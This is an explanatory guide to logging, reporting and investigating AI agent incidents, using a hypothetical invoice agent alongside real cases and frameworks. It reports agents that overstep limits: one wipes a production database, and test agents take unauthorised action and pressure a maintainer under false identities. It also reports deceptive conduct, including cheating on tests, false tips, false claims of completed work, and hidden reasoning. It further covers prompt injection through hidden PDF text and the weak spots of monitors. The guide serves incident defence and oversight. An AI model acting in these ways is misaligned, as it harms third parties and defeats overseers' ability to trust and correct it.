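# Reporting and Logging Incidents Caused by AI Agents

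## What counts as an agent incident

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a program that runs code. Because it acts as well as writes, it can fail in ways that a plain chatbot cannot, such as deleting a table, paying the wrong supplier or writing to a stranger. Organisations that run agents therefore log the agents' actions automatically, collect reports of failures, investigate them and notify anyone they are required to notify. Most of these practices come from computer security, and parts of them fit agents poorly.

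### One run, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a small firm gives an agent access to its invoice database and mail account, and an employee asks it to find the invoices that Harlow Ltd has not paid and draft a reminder.

1. Instruction. The request reaches the harness, which is the ordinary software around the AI model.
2. Context. The harness assembles everything the model will read: the request, the firm's standing rules, a description of each tool, and whatever earlier steps have left behind.
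3. Model output. The model produces text. This may be an answer for the employee, or a request in a fixed format to run a named tool with given arguments, here a database search for Harlow's unpaid invoices.
4. Tool call. The harness runs the search if the agent's permissions allow it. Some firms have a person approve certain calls first.
5. Result. The database returns eleven invoices, and the harness adds them to the context.
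6. Next step. The model reads the longer context and produces its next output, perhaps a request to open one of the invoices. The loop goes on until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

The term "tool call" covers both the request and its result. A trace is the time-ordered record of a whole run, including approvals.

The model executes nothing, so every action passes through software that can record or refuse it. The weak spot is the model's context, where the employee's request and the text of a customer's PDF both arrive as text. Nothing guarantees that the model will treat the request as an instruction and the PDF only as information.

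### Three ways for a run to go wrong

An unexpected tool call is an attempted or completed call that the task, the instructions or the agent's permissions did not provide for. For example, an agent might send an email when the employee only asked it for a draft.

An authoritative hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the agent presents as established fact. The statement can be about the agent's own actions. In the Harlow case, the agent reports that it checked all eleven invoices, but the trace shows that it opened seven.

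Prompt injection is text that someone writes into material the agent reads, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. Suppose a PDF contains a line in white type telling any AI assistant to replace the bank details on file, and the next call in the trace replaces them. That is a suspected injection until someone confirms that the line caused the call. The sequence is strong evidence, but agents also make strange calls without being told to.

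More than one of these failures can occur in the same run. The change of bank details is an unexpected tool call whatever caused it, and if the agent writes in its closing summary that it changed nothing, the summary is a hallucination.

An unexpected tool call occurred at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent doing a routine job found credentials that did not match and responded by wiping the company's entire production database, including backups. The chief executive explained that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

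### Log, report, incident record, notification

People often use these words interchangeably. They name different things, with different makers.

| | Where it comes from | In the Harlow case |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Software writes it automatically, for good runs and bad | The search, the eleven invoices and the sent email, each with its time |
| Report | Somebody says that something is wrong | Harlow's bookkeeper rings about an email that nobody at the firm remembers sending |
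| Incident record | A member of staff opens a case file for one event | The bookkeeper's complaint, the relevant part of the trace, the classification, the decisions, the cause and the corrective actions |
| Notification | The organisation tells outsiders | A letter to Harlow, and perhaps a message to the agent's supplier or to a regulator |

A firm with perfect logs may still be unaware of failures recorded in them if it has no way to receive reports, and a firm that receives reports but keeps no logs cannot check them. Many reports will never lead to a notification, and a case file is useful partly because it shows why.

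### Where the OECD draws the line

The most widely portable definitions come from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. They took more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers, as the OECD's own account, *Name it to tame it*, relates. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident, in the wording that beSpacific reproduces, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

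- injury or damage to the health of a person or group;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is a danger that could lead to an AI incident but has not yet caused harm. The OECD also defines more severe categories, which are serious hazards, serious incidents and, most severe of all, AI disasters. It lets each jurisdiction decide which categories to address.

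Whether an event counts as an incident depends on whether it caused harm. The deleted PocketOS database looks like harm to property. Harlow's altered bank details are a hazard until a payment goes to the wrong account, and an incident afterwards. The unrequested email is probably neither, although the agent had no instruction to send it. The word "indirectly" matters for hallucinations because a false statement usually causes harm through the person who believes it.

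An organisation that opened a case file only for events that meet the OECD definition of an incident would therefore miss most of its early warnings. It is more useful for a deployer to define an incident as an event in which an agent's behaviour caused harm or broke a control, and a near-miss as an event that did neither but foreseeably could have. Laws and standards define these terms differently, so anyone who keeps records or publishes statistics has to state which definition they used.

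### Why ordinary security response fits badly

The older model for this work in the United States is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61, revision 3. It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. Its definition of an incident, taken from a 2014 statute, covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers violations of law, security policy or acceptable use policy, and imminent threats of such jeopardy or violations.

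An agent's actions can meet that definition without any intruder, for instance by breaking an acceptable use policy. But all seven of Nelson and colleagues' examples involve an attacker, who floods a website, steals credentials or deploys ransomware. They also describe the "Detect" function as finding possible attacks and compromises, so a team that works this way starts by looking for an intruder.

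An incident caused by an AI agent may have no human attacker behind it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised action in the real world. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes how one agent tried to place malicious code in an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The test shows that an agent can produce what looks like an intrusion while working on the task its operator set. The rate of 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often commercial products misbehave, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

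The credentials are often valid too. A purchasing agent may hold an account that can place orders when its task is only to compare offers, and the login system does not distinguish between what the account permits and what the task requires. ExecutiveGov's summary of a May 2026 NIST workshop lists prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions among the things that conventional network, device and identity monitoring may not capture. Containment is also harder. Responders usually isolate the affected machine, but an agent reaches many connected services, and isolating one host may leave the others open to it.

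Agent failures are also difficult to reproduce. An engineer investigating a conventional bug tries to trigger it again, but an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions. If the harness did not save a trace of the original run, a rerun may succeed and leave the failure unexplained.

Hallucinations fit the usual notion of an incident least well because, unlike a server crash, they don't trigger an alarm. A wrong answer arrives in the same format as a right one, and every system involved reports normal operation. The error is caught only if someone happens to know better or the answer is later checked against the source.

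Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It also warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

The older model still applies to agents, since stolen credentials and malicious software threaten them too, and somebody has to preserve evidence and restore systems. NIST plans to extend it. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating attacks in which the AI system is the object, such as prompt injection, from misuse or malfunction in which it is the subject, such as hallucination. MeriTalk reports that NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop, uses this division in a planned revision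 of SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines for either part, so deployers do not yet have a finished federal guide to incidents in which an agent errs without being attacked.

### The key practices of October 2026

American guidance exists for one class of agent failure. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

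ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications and non-statutory documents. "SI" in these documents therefore does not imply that a system exceeds human ability. A Russian news article, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), gives the order's number as 14434. The change also extends to names, such as that of NIST's AI centre, which was CAISI in May and had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by October.

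The document centres on the "SI control incident", which National Law Review defines as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in a conventional cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outside parties, so Harlow's email could qualify if it were significant enough.

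The federal definition mostly excludes the other two failures. The word "uninstructed" rules out actions directed by an adversary, including those caused by prompt injection. A hallucination that leads to no action compromises no control. A deployer that copied this definition into its own policy would have a category for only one of its three common problems.

That is more a consequence of the intended audience than a defect. The practices address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as having particularly in mind "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, are a secondary audience to whom the practices "may also apply". In TechRadar's *NIST published the script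 for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to this order of priority. He says that four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent action between July and October 2026, and that about half of these reached an outside party. The gap he points to is real, though Mitiga has a commercial interest in the security of those outsiders.

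The document is voluntary and states that it is not legal or compliance guidance. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review still predict that it will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, citing contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already released joint guidance on adopting agentic AI services on 1 May 2026, so the lawyers overstate when they call the October document the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents. The October document is narrower than the joint guidance, and it is new in treating an agent's own departure from its task as a class of incident.

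### The order of work

A deployer's work starts with logging, before anything goes wrong, because nobody can reconstruct an unlogged run. Next, the deployer sets up a way to receive reports from staff, customers, outsiders and automatic monitors. Someone then classifies each report by the possible type of failure, its severity, and whether it meets any definition that carries duties. The team contains the agent, examines the evidence, notifies anyone the facts or the law require it to notify, finds the cause and checks the fix. Last, it compares the case with others and changes the permissions, instructions or controls that allowed the incident.

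Real cases will not follow this order. If an agent is deleting records, somebody should stop it before anyone classifies the incident, and a legal deadline for notification can expire while the cause is still unknown. The lessons don't have to wait for the end either. The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 placed them in a formal review after the incident, at a time when most incidents were over within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues now advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them, since recovery often takes weeks or months. Sharing them quickly is even more important with agents, because another copy may be running the same task with the same permissions.

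## What to log, and how to keep it

Harlow's bookkeeper may call about the unexplained email weeks after the agent sent it. A rerun is unlikely to reproduce the failure by then, so the firm depends on what the harness recorded at the time. For the same reason, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends preserving the model's raw output, the settings, the user's prompt and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives on every run).

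### The fields of a trace

Anyone choosing log fields can start from the questions an investigator will ask later.

| Field | What an investigator can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Run, step and parent-run identifiers, with times | Which events belong together, and in what order they happened |
| User, agent and credential identifiers | Who asked for the task, which agent did it, and whose access rights it used |
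| Model, prompt, tool-description and harness versions | Whether a recent change could explain the failure, and which other runs had the same set-up |
| Retrieved text, with its source | What the agent had read before it acted or made a claim |
| Tool name and exact arguments | What the agent tried to do |
| Tool result | What came back, and whether the agent's later account of it is true |
| Refused and blocked calls | What the agent attempted before a control stopped it |
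| Approvals | Who allowed the action, and what that person saw |
| Memory writes | Whether text from this run could affect later runs |
| Reasoning text, where available | Possible explanations to check against the other fields |

The log needs separate identifiers for user, agent and credential because agents often work through someone else's account. If the invoice agent logs in to the mail server as the employee, the server lists her as the sender of every message, and only the harness's log shows which ones the agent sent. When an agent starts other agents, the log also needs to link each new run to the run that started it. Without that link, an investigator who finds a strange deletion may never be able to trace it to the original request.

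The log should record the versions of both the model and the tool descriptions. A supplier can switch a general model name to a newer model without the firm changing anything, so the harness should log both the name it requested and the exact name returned with each response. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, warn that a tool that looks innocuous can carry a prompt injection in its description, which the model may read before it opens any documents.

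The harness should save retrieved text in the form in which the model received it. A web address or file name is not enough, because the source may change or disappear. If a PDF contains a line hidden in white type, a person who opens it will see nothing odd, but the extracted text will include the line. With the saved text, a reviewer can also tell whether an agent that hallucinated had misread a source or had no source at all.

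Harnesses sometimes correct the arguments in a model's tool call before running it, and they often shorten a long result before passing it back. The log should hold both the original and the changed version. Otherwise an investigator may blame the model for ignoring something it never received. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages.

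A simple harness logs only the calls it executes, so it can miss refused ones. If the invoice agent tried five times to open the payroll table, was refused each time, and then finished its task normally, a log of completed calls would show an ordinary run. The entry for a refusal should name the rule that stopped the call, and the following entries will show whether the agent gave up or tried another route.

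An approval is good evidence only if the log ties it to one specific action. An entry that reads "Approved: send email" does not show that the approver saw the recipient's address. Each entry should record who decided, when, and the exact arguments the approver was shown, so that an investigator can compare them with the ones the harness executed.

Some agents keep notes from one run to the next. An instruction injected through a document can get into these notes and resurface weeks later in a run that never opened the document. The log should record each write to the notes, with the run it came from, and each later read, so that the team can list the runs that a bad note may have affected.

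Some models write reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents cheated by skipping tests, and its reasoning showed that it had planned to. They also cite findings that written reasoning does not always match the process behind the output, and that training which penalises bad reasoning can lead a model to hide it. An investigator should therefore use reasoning text to form hypotheses, then test them against the tool calls and results. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, or leave it out entirely.

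Logging every model call in full takes a lot of space because the harness resends the whole context at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), a run of 20 steps sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new. The harness can instead store each piece of text once and log a list of the pieces the model received at each step, which cuts the volume by about 90% in this example. It also has to record in the list where it dropped or summarised earlier text.

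### A sample entry

This is how a log might record the change to Harlow's bank details. Values that begin with "c-" point to text in a separate store.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:32.118Z",
  "run": "r-7f3a", "step": 9, "parent_run": null,
  "user": "emp-014", "agent": "invoice-helper", "credential": "svc-invoices",
  "model": "example-model-2026-08-11", "prompt": "v31", "harness": "4.2.0",
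  "read_since_last_step": [{"source": "mail/5512/attachment.pdf", "text": "c-88213"}],
  "tool": "accounts.update_bank_details", "arguments": "c-88214",
  "permission": "allowed", "rule": "accounts-write", "approval": null,
  "result": "ok", "result_text": "c-88215",
  "prev_hash": "9b1c...", "hash": "e07d..."
}
```

The agent read a PDF attachment and then changed the bank details without approval. An investigator would next read the PDF's text and the arguments. If the new account number appears in the hidden line and nowhere else in the run, that is much stronger evidence of an injection than the order of events alone. Whatever the PDF contained, the entry also shows that the firm made a mistake by giving an agent that drafts payment reminders permission to change bank details.

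### What belongs in a report, and what to hold back

A deployer will not want to send entries like this to everyone who asks about an incident. Ezell and colleagues address this by separating what a report should include by default from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who request it. They noticed that public AI incident databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely contain prompts, reasoning text or records of tool use. These databases can show that a type of failure is common, but seldom why a particular failure happened.

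| | In the report by default | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Technical and training documents, a change log for each version, and in severe cases secure access to the system itself |
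| Tool information | Each tool's identity, version, functions and instructions, the services it reaches, its access requirements, and the data it collects about users | Calls attempted and made, data returned, how the agent gained access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

"Every other component" includes the filters around the model, the code that interprets its output, and any second model that checks the first. Separate logs for each let an investigator find where a run went wrong. For example, if a filter removed a warning before the model could read it, the model's log alone would not show the removal.

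Of the items to log, deployers are most likely to overlook the tool's state. An agent's log may include the call that placed an order but not what was already in the shopping basket. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar gap with browsers, where snapshots from one session won't show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier one. They also suggest that developers ask users for the evidence users hold, such as the permissions they granted and the software on their machines.

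No single organisation holds everything in the table. The invoice firm has its prompts, tool records and database contents. The model's developer has the training documents and perhaps the full reasoning text. If a deployer waits until after an incident to ask what the developer keeps, the developer may have already deleted the records, so it is better to settle this when signing the contract.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how missing information limits incident analysis. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could infer from the public advisories that Copilot's safeguards had caught neither the malicious input nor the outgoing data, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken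 the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning text and a record of changes to the defences.

The paper is a useful checklist because it links each item of information to the kinds of cause that item can help identify. But it is still a proposal. It works through one public case without access to the logs, and it does not measure whether investigators reach better diagnoses with the fuller record.

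### OpenTelemetry and CoSAI compared

A deployer can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. The basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) gives an example from VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant. One span covers the whole agent run and contains a smaller span for each call to the model and each use of a tool.

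A deployer who switches on standard logging gets metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, but by default no prompts or tool arguments. In the Harlow case, the record would show when the agent used the email tool, but not the recipient or the message, which the bookkeeper is calling about.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that tools should capture instructions, messages and outputs only if the user opts in, because this content is sensitive and often large. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. The conventions give three options: record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. They recommend external storage for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, because the deployer can then set separate access rules for the content.

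Automatic logging can also miss whole tools, because application code often runs a tool directly. The conventions encourage developers to add records by hand for any calls that automatic logging misses. An investigator who finds no entry for a call should therefore check whether that tool was being logged before concluding that the call never happened.

The conventions are still unfinished, so field names can change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that they now have their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of 21 August, the conventions still had "Development" status and the new repository had no official release. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the field for the model's provider has been renamed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Older logging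 software keeps using the old names unless an operator changes the setting, so a search across a year of logs may need both. It helps to save the version of the conventions with each trace.

The standard fields also have gaps. In its commentary *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, TinyFish objects that the conventions have no attribute for a human approval and no way to bind an approval to the action it authorised. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* supports the objection, and it also lacks a dedicated field for refused calls. The new repository may fill some of these gaps, and Wang says it already defines memory operations. Deployers should check it first, then add their own fields for whatever is still missing.

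CoSAI wrote its list for security teams. It names ten kinds of telemetry, from tool calls to the start-up and shutdown of AI systems, and twelve attributes to record:

- the time, the identity that acted, and an identifier for the trace or session;
- the text of the prompt and the text of the output;
- the model's name and version;
- documents retrieved and tools called;
- token use, response time, a confidence score, and measures of drift, meaning change over time in the model's inputs or outputs.

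CoSAI differs most from OpenTelemetry in treating the full text of prompts and outputs as essential. OpenTelemetry's defaults suit a developer who wants to know why a run was slow or expensive, but CoSAI's list is better for finding out whether an attacker steered it. A deployer can use OpenTelemetry's field names and still collect the content CoSAI asks for, preferably in external storage. None of CoSAI's twelve attributes covers approvals, refused calls or memory writes, so a deployer who follows both documents still has to add fields for these.

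The confidence score is of limited use for hallucinations that sound authoritative, because a model can assign a high probability to a false sentence. Some services also return no score for free text. CoSAI suggests that very low scores can reveal uncertainty or tampering, but a reviewer needs the source documents to check whether a statement is true.

### Why random sampling loses incidents

Monitoring systems often save space by keeping only a random sample of runs. This works well for measuring average speed or cost, but badly for incidents, because they are rare and someone may ask about a specific one.

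Suppose a harness keeps each run with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and 10 runs go wrong. The chance that it discards all ten, leaving the firm with no trace of the problem, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That chance falls below 5% only once 29 runs have gone wrong (0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%). The odds are worse for the bookkeeper's complaint, because she is asking about one particular run, and there is a 90% chance that the firm no longer has it.

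Much of the difficulty in choosing which runs to keep comes from choosing too early. A harness that chooses at the start of a run can use only what it knows then. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, requested model, and server address and port as fields that can matter for sampling a model call and should be available when the call starts. None of them indicates whether the run will go wrong.

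A harness can instead choose which runs to keep after they end, saving every run that contained an error, a refused call, a memory write or an action outside the firm. This catches many unexpected tool calls but does little to identify hallucinations, because a run that ends in a false statement may look normal. It is safer to keep every run in full for a limited period before discarding any. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for this. Under them, logging software may let a deployer add its own code to upload content, and if so, should run that code whether or not the sampler kept the span.

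### Protecting the log from changes

An agent that can delete records may also be able to delete the logs of what it did. PocketOS lost its backups along with its production database, and any logs accessible with the same credentials could have been lost too. The harness should therefore send log entries to storage where the agent has no account. The harness's account there should be able to add entries but not change or remove them.

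If a coding agent shares a machine with the harness, it could alter a local log file before the nightly upload. Sending each entry immediately removes most of that opportunity. The harness should also write one entry before it runs a call and another when the result arrives, so that the first entry survives if the agent's action crashes the machine. For high-risk tools, a deployer can also have the harness refuse any call that it cannot log.

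These measures do not protect against an administrator, or against an intruder who has taken over the log store. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, written H below, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same value. If e_i is the i-th log entry and the sign || means joining two pieces of data, each entry gets the value

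`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

where the starting value h_0 is fixed in advance. Each value therefore depends on the new entry and on the value before it. Suppose somebody edits entry 9 to hide the change to Harlow's bank details. Its hash no longer matches. Entry 10's hash depended on entry 9's, so it fails too, and so does every later one. An auditor who holds a trustworthy copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain from the beginning and compare. A match means that nobody has altered, removed, inserted or reordered any entry up to that point.

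The harness should regularly send the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators cannot change, such as an auditor's system. Without that separate copy, someone who controls the entire store could edit entry 9 and recalculate all the hashes after it, or delete the last twenty entries, and the chain would still be valid. With hourly copies, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries undetected.

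A hash chain can detect damage to the log but cannot repair it, so the firm still needs a second copy. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. If a faulty harness recorded "refused" for a call that it carried out, the chain would preserve the mistake. Nor can the chain reveal an event that nobody logged.

An investigator needs records from outside the harness to check the trace for false or missing entries. CoSAI recommends keeping the logs of connected components, such as web servers and databases, for reconstructing an incident. The investigator should look for events that appear in either set of records but not the other. If the mail server lists a message to Harlow and the trace has no such call, a person sent it, the harness failed to log it, or the agent found another route, perhaps through a script it had written. If the trace has a call marked "sent"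 and the mail server has no message, the tool returned a false result or the message got stuck. The same check catches an agent that falsely claims to have sent an email.

Matching the agent's log to the receiving system's log is much easier if the harness attaches the run and step identifiers to each request, so that they appear in both logs, and if both systems keep accurate clocks. When the receiving system belongs to another company, the deployer has to ask that company for the records before it deletes them.

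The log itself can also be hazardous, because a complete trace of a prompt injection includes the injected text. An investigator who asks an AI assistant to summarise the trace exposes the assistant to that text. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment. It would also be sensible to limit the assistant to read-only tools.

### Investigation against privacy

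The invoice agent's traces contain customers' names, bank details and correspondence. Thousands of traces stored in one place would attract thieves, and some staff who can read the log may not have permission to read the database the data came from. European data protection law also requires organisations to limit how much personal data they keep and for how long. Yet an investigator rarely knows in advance which sentence of a trace will matter. Deployers have several ways to reduce this conflict between protecting personal data and keeping evidence, and most deployers will need to combine them.

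Redaction removes sensitive values before storage. Passwords and access keys should always be removed, since an investigator needs to know which key the agent used but not its value. Other removals can destroy evidence. If the software replaces every bank account number with the same placeholder, nobody can tell from the trace that Harlow's number changed. A better method is to replace each number with a code calculated from it using a secret key, so that identical numbers get the same code and different numbers get different codes. Automatic redaction can also miss sensitive information, as when a filter that looks for account numbers lets through a sentence about a customer's illness.

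Another choice is to encrypt the content and store it separately, as in the sample entry. Many people can then read the metadata to monitor the agent, while a few can decrypt the text, and the system logs each time they do. Separate storage also makes it possible to delete personal data, which would break the hash chain if the data were inside a chained entry. If the entry contains only a hash of the text, the firm can delete the text and the chain will still verify. Someone could still recover a short value, such as an account number, by hashing every possibility until one matched. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, provided that the firm stores the random number with the content and deletes the two together.

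The firm also has to decide how long to keep the content. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial default period and extending it if an investigation requires more. They cite Anthropic, which in May 2025 kept its commercial customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest a longer initial period for riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or using an account that can make purchases. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which the supplier stored nothing by default. A deployer with such an agreement may hold the only copy of the trace.

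A short default retention period works only if someone suspects a problem before it ends. Blocked calls are apparent immediately, but a false statement may go unnoticed until a customer checks an annual account. Thirty days may therefore be enough for the first and far too short for the second. A deployer can check how long its past incident reports took to arrive and set a retention period that covers most of them.

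As soon as someone suspects an incident, the firm should place a hold on log deletion, without waiting for confirmation. The hold should cover more than the run in question. For a suspected injection, the firm should preserve every run that read the same document or any memory entry that came from it. For an unexpected tool call, it should preserve other runs with the same agent version and permissions. The hold needs an owner and a review date, or it will gradually become permanent.

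### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets logging rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that chases unpaid invoices normally would not.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring by both the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and the deployer. The article specifies minimum log fields only for certain remote biometric identification systems. Those fields include the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the results.

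Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers for the logs they control. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. These duties are separate from the duty to report serious incidents.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers the recruitment agent. The 2028 date is for AI in products that EU safety law already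 regulates.

A deployer of a high-risk agent will then need to keep logs well beyond a 30-day default. The Act does not specify whether six months of metadata would be enough if the firm had already deleted the prompts and arguments. The answer depends on whether the remaining log still serves the purposes in Article 12. A list of tool names and times would probably not show that an agent had begun rejecting applicants for a bad reason.

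## How failures come to be reported

A complete log is of little use until someone has a reason to open it. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to detect it. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the police heard about the incident in early October and criticised the delay.

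A deployer can shorten such delays by giving everyone who might notice a failure an easy way to report it. CoSAI lists internal reports, user complaints and supplier alerts as intake channels. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the US guidance of October 2026 also calls for inbound reporting channels.

### Users and staff

Users are usually the first to notice that a result is not what they asked for. An employee who asked for a draft will find out that the agent sent the email if she looks in her sent folder. She is unlikely to notice that the agent changed bank details in another system, or made a false statement that she has no reason to doubt. A report button beside each answer works best for users, because the harness can attach the run identifier and the time. If reporting takes more effort than that, many users will just correct the mistake and carry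 on.

Staff who approve an agent's calls or reconcile the accounts see many runs, so they can spot patterns, such as an agent that keeps requesting an odd permission. But they may stop noticing behaviour that has become familiar. They may also have a reason to keep quiet, since the person who discovers a bad payment may be the one who approved it. Staff therefore need a way to report that bypasses their line manager.

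### Automated monitors

A monitor is software that checks calls against rules, or a second AI model that reads the trace for signs of trouble. It can raise an alert within seconds of a refused call or a burst of deletions, but it is weaker when every step looks normal. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, tested monitoring models on agents with hidden side tasks. The monitors did comparatively well when an agent downloaded malware, which a single call can reveal, and comparatively badly when an agent favored expensive flights, because each booking looked ordinary.

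Alerts should go into the same queue as reports from people, and a named person should review them. In a letter to Anthropic about its evaluation environments, Rep. Casar's office asked for the second time whether anyone had seen unexpected outbound network traffic before 23 July. It also asked whether network logs existed and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The reviewer will need time, because even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms when almost all runs are harmless.

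### People outside the organisation

Outsiders are often the first to notice harm because they are the ones it affects. Harlow's bookkeeper knows about the strange email before anyone at the invoice firm does, but she cannot tell whether an agent sent it, let alone which one. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting at the time.

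Every message, order or form that an agent submits should carry a contact address and a reference that the firm can match to a specific run of the agent. Outsiders should be able to use the address without an account, and whoever reads the reports must be able to have the agent stopped quickly.

A supplier may know about a failure before its customers do but be slow to report it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a system there. Supplier alerts are useful, but deployers should not rely on them.

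### Security researchers

Researchers can find a way to inject instructions into an agent before an attacker uses it. They usually test from outside, so they learn little about how the agent behaves in ordinary use. Some don't report what they find because they don't know where to send it or fear legal action.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes three ways to improve the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI: standardised flaw reports with agreed rules for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to every affected company. "Flaw" covers more than security vulnerabilities and can include a tendency to invent facts.

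*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms required between 4 and about 20 fields, and the longest had 53 fields in total. Most forms collected the model's name but had no standard field for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers said they needed these details to fix problems. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several developers often had to fill in a different form for each.

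Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system that lets a reporter fill in one form and send it to several recipients. The form has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. The team consulted 49 experts and had security researchers test early versions on real flaws, but has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

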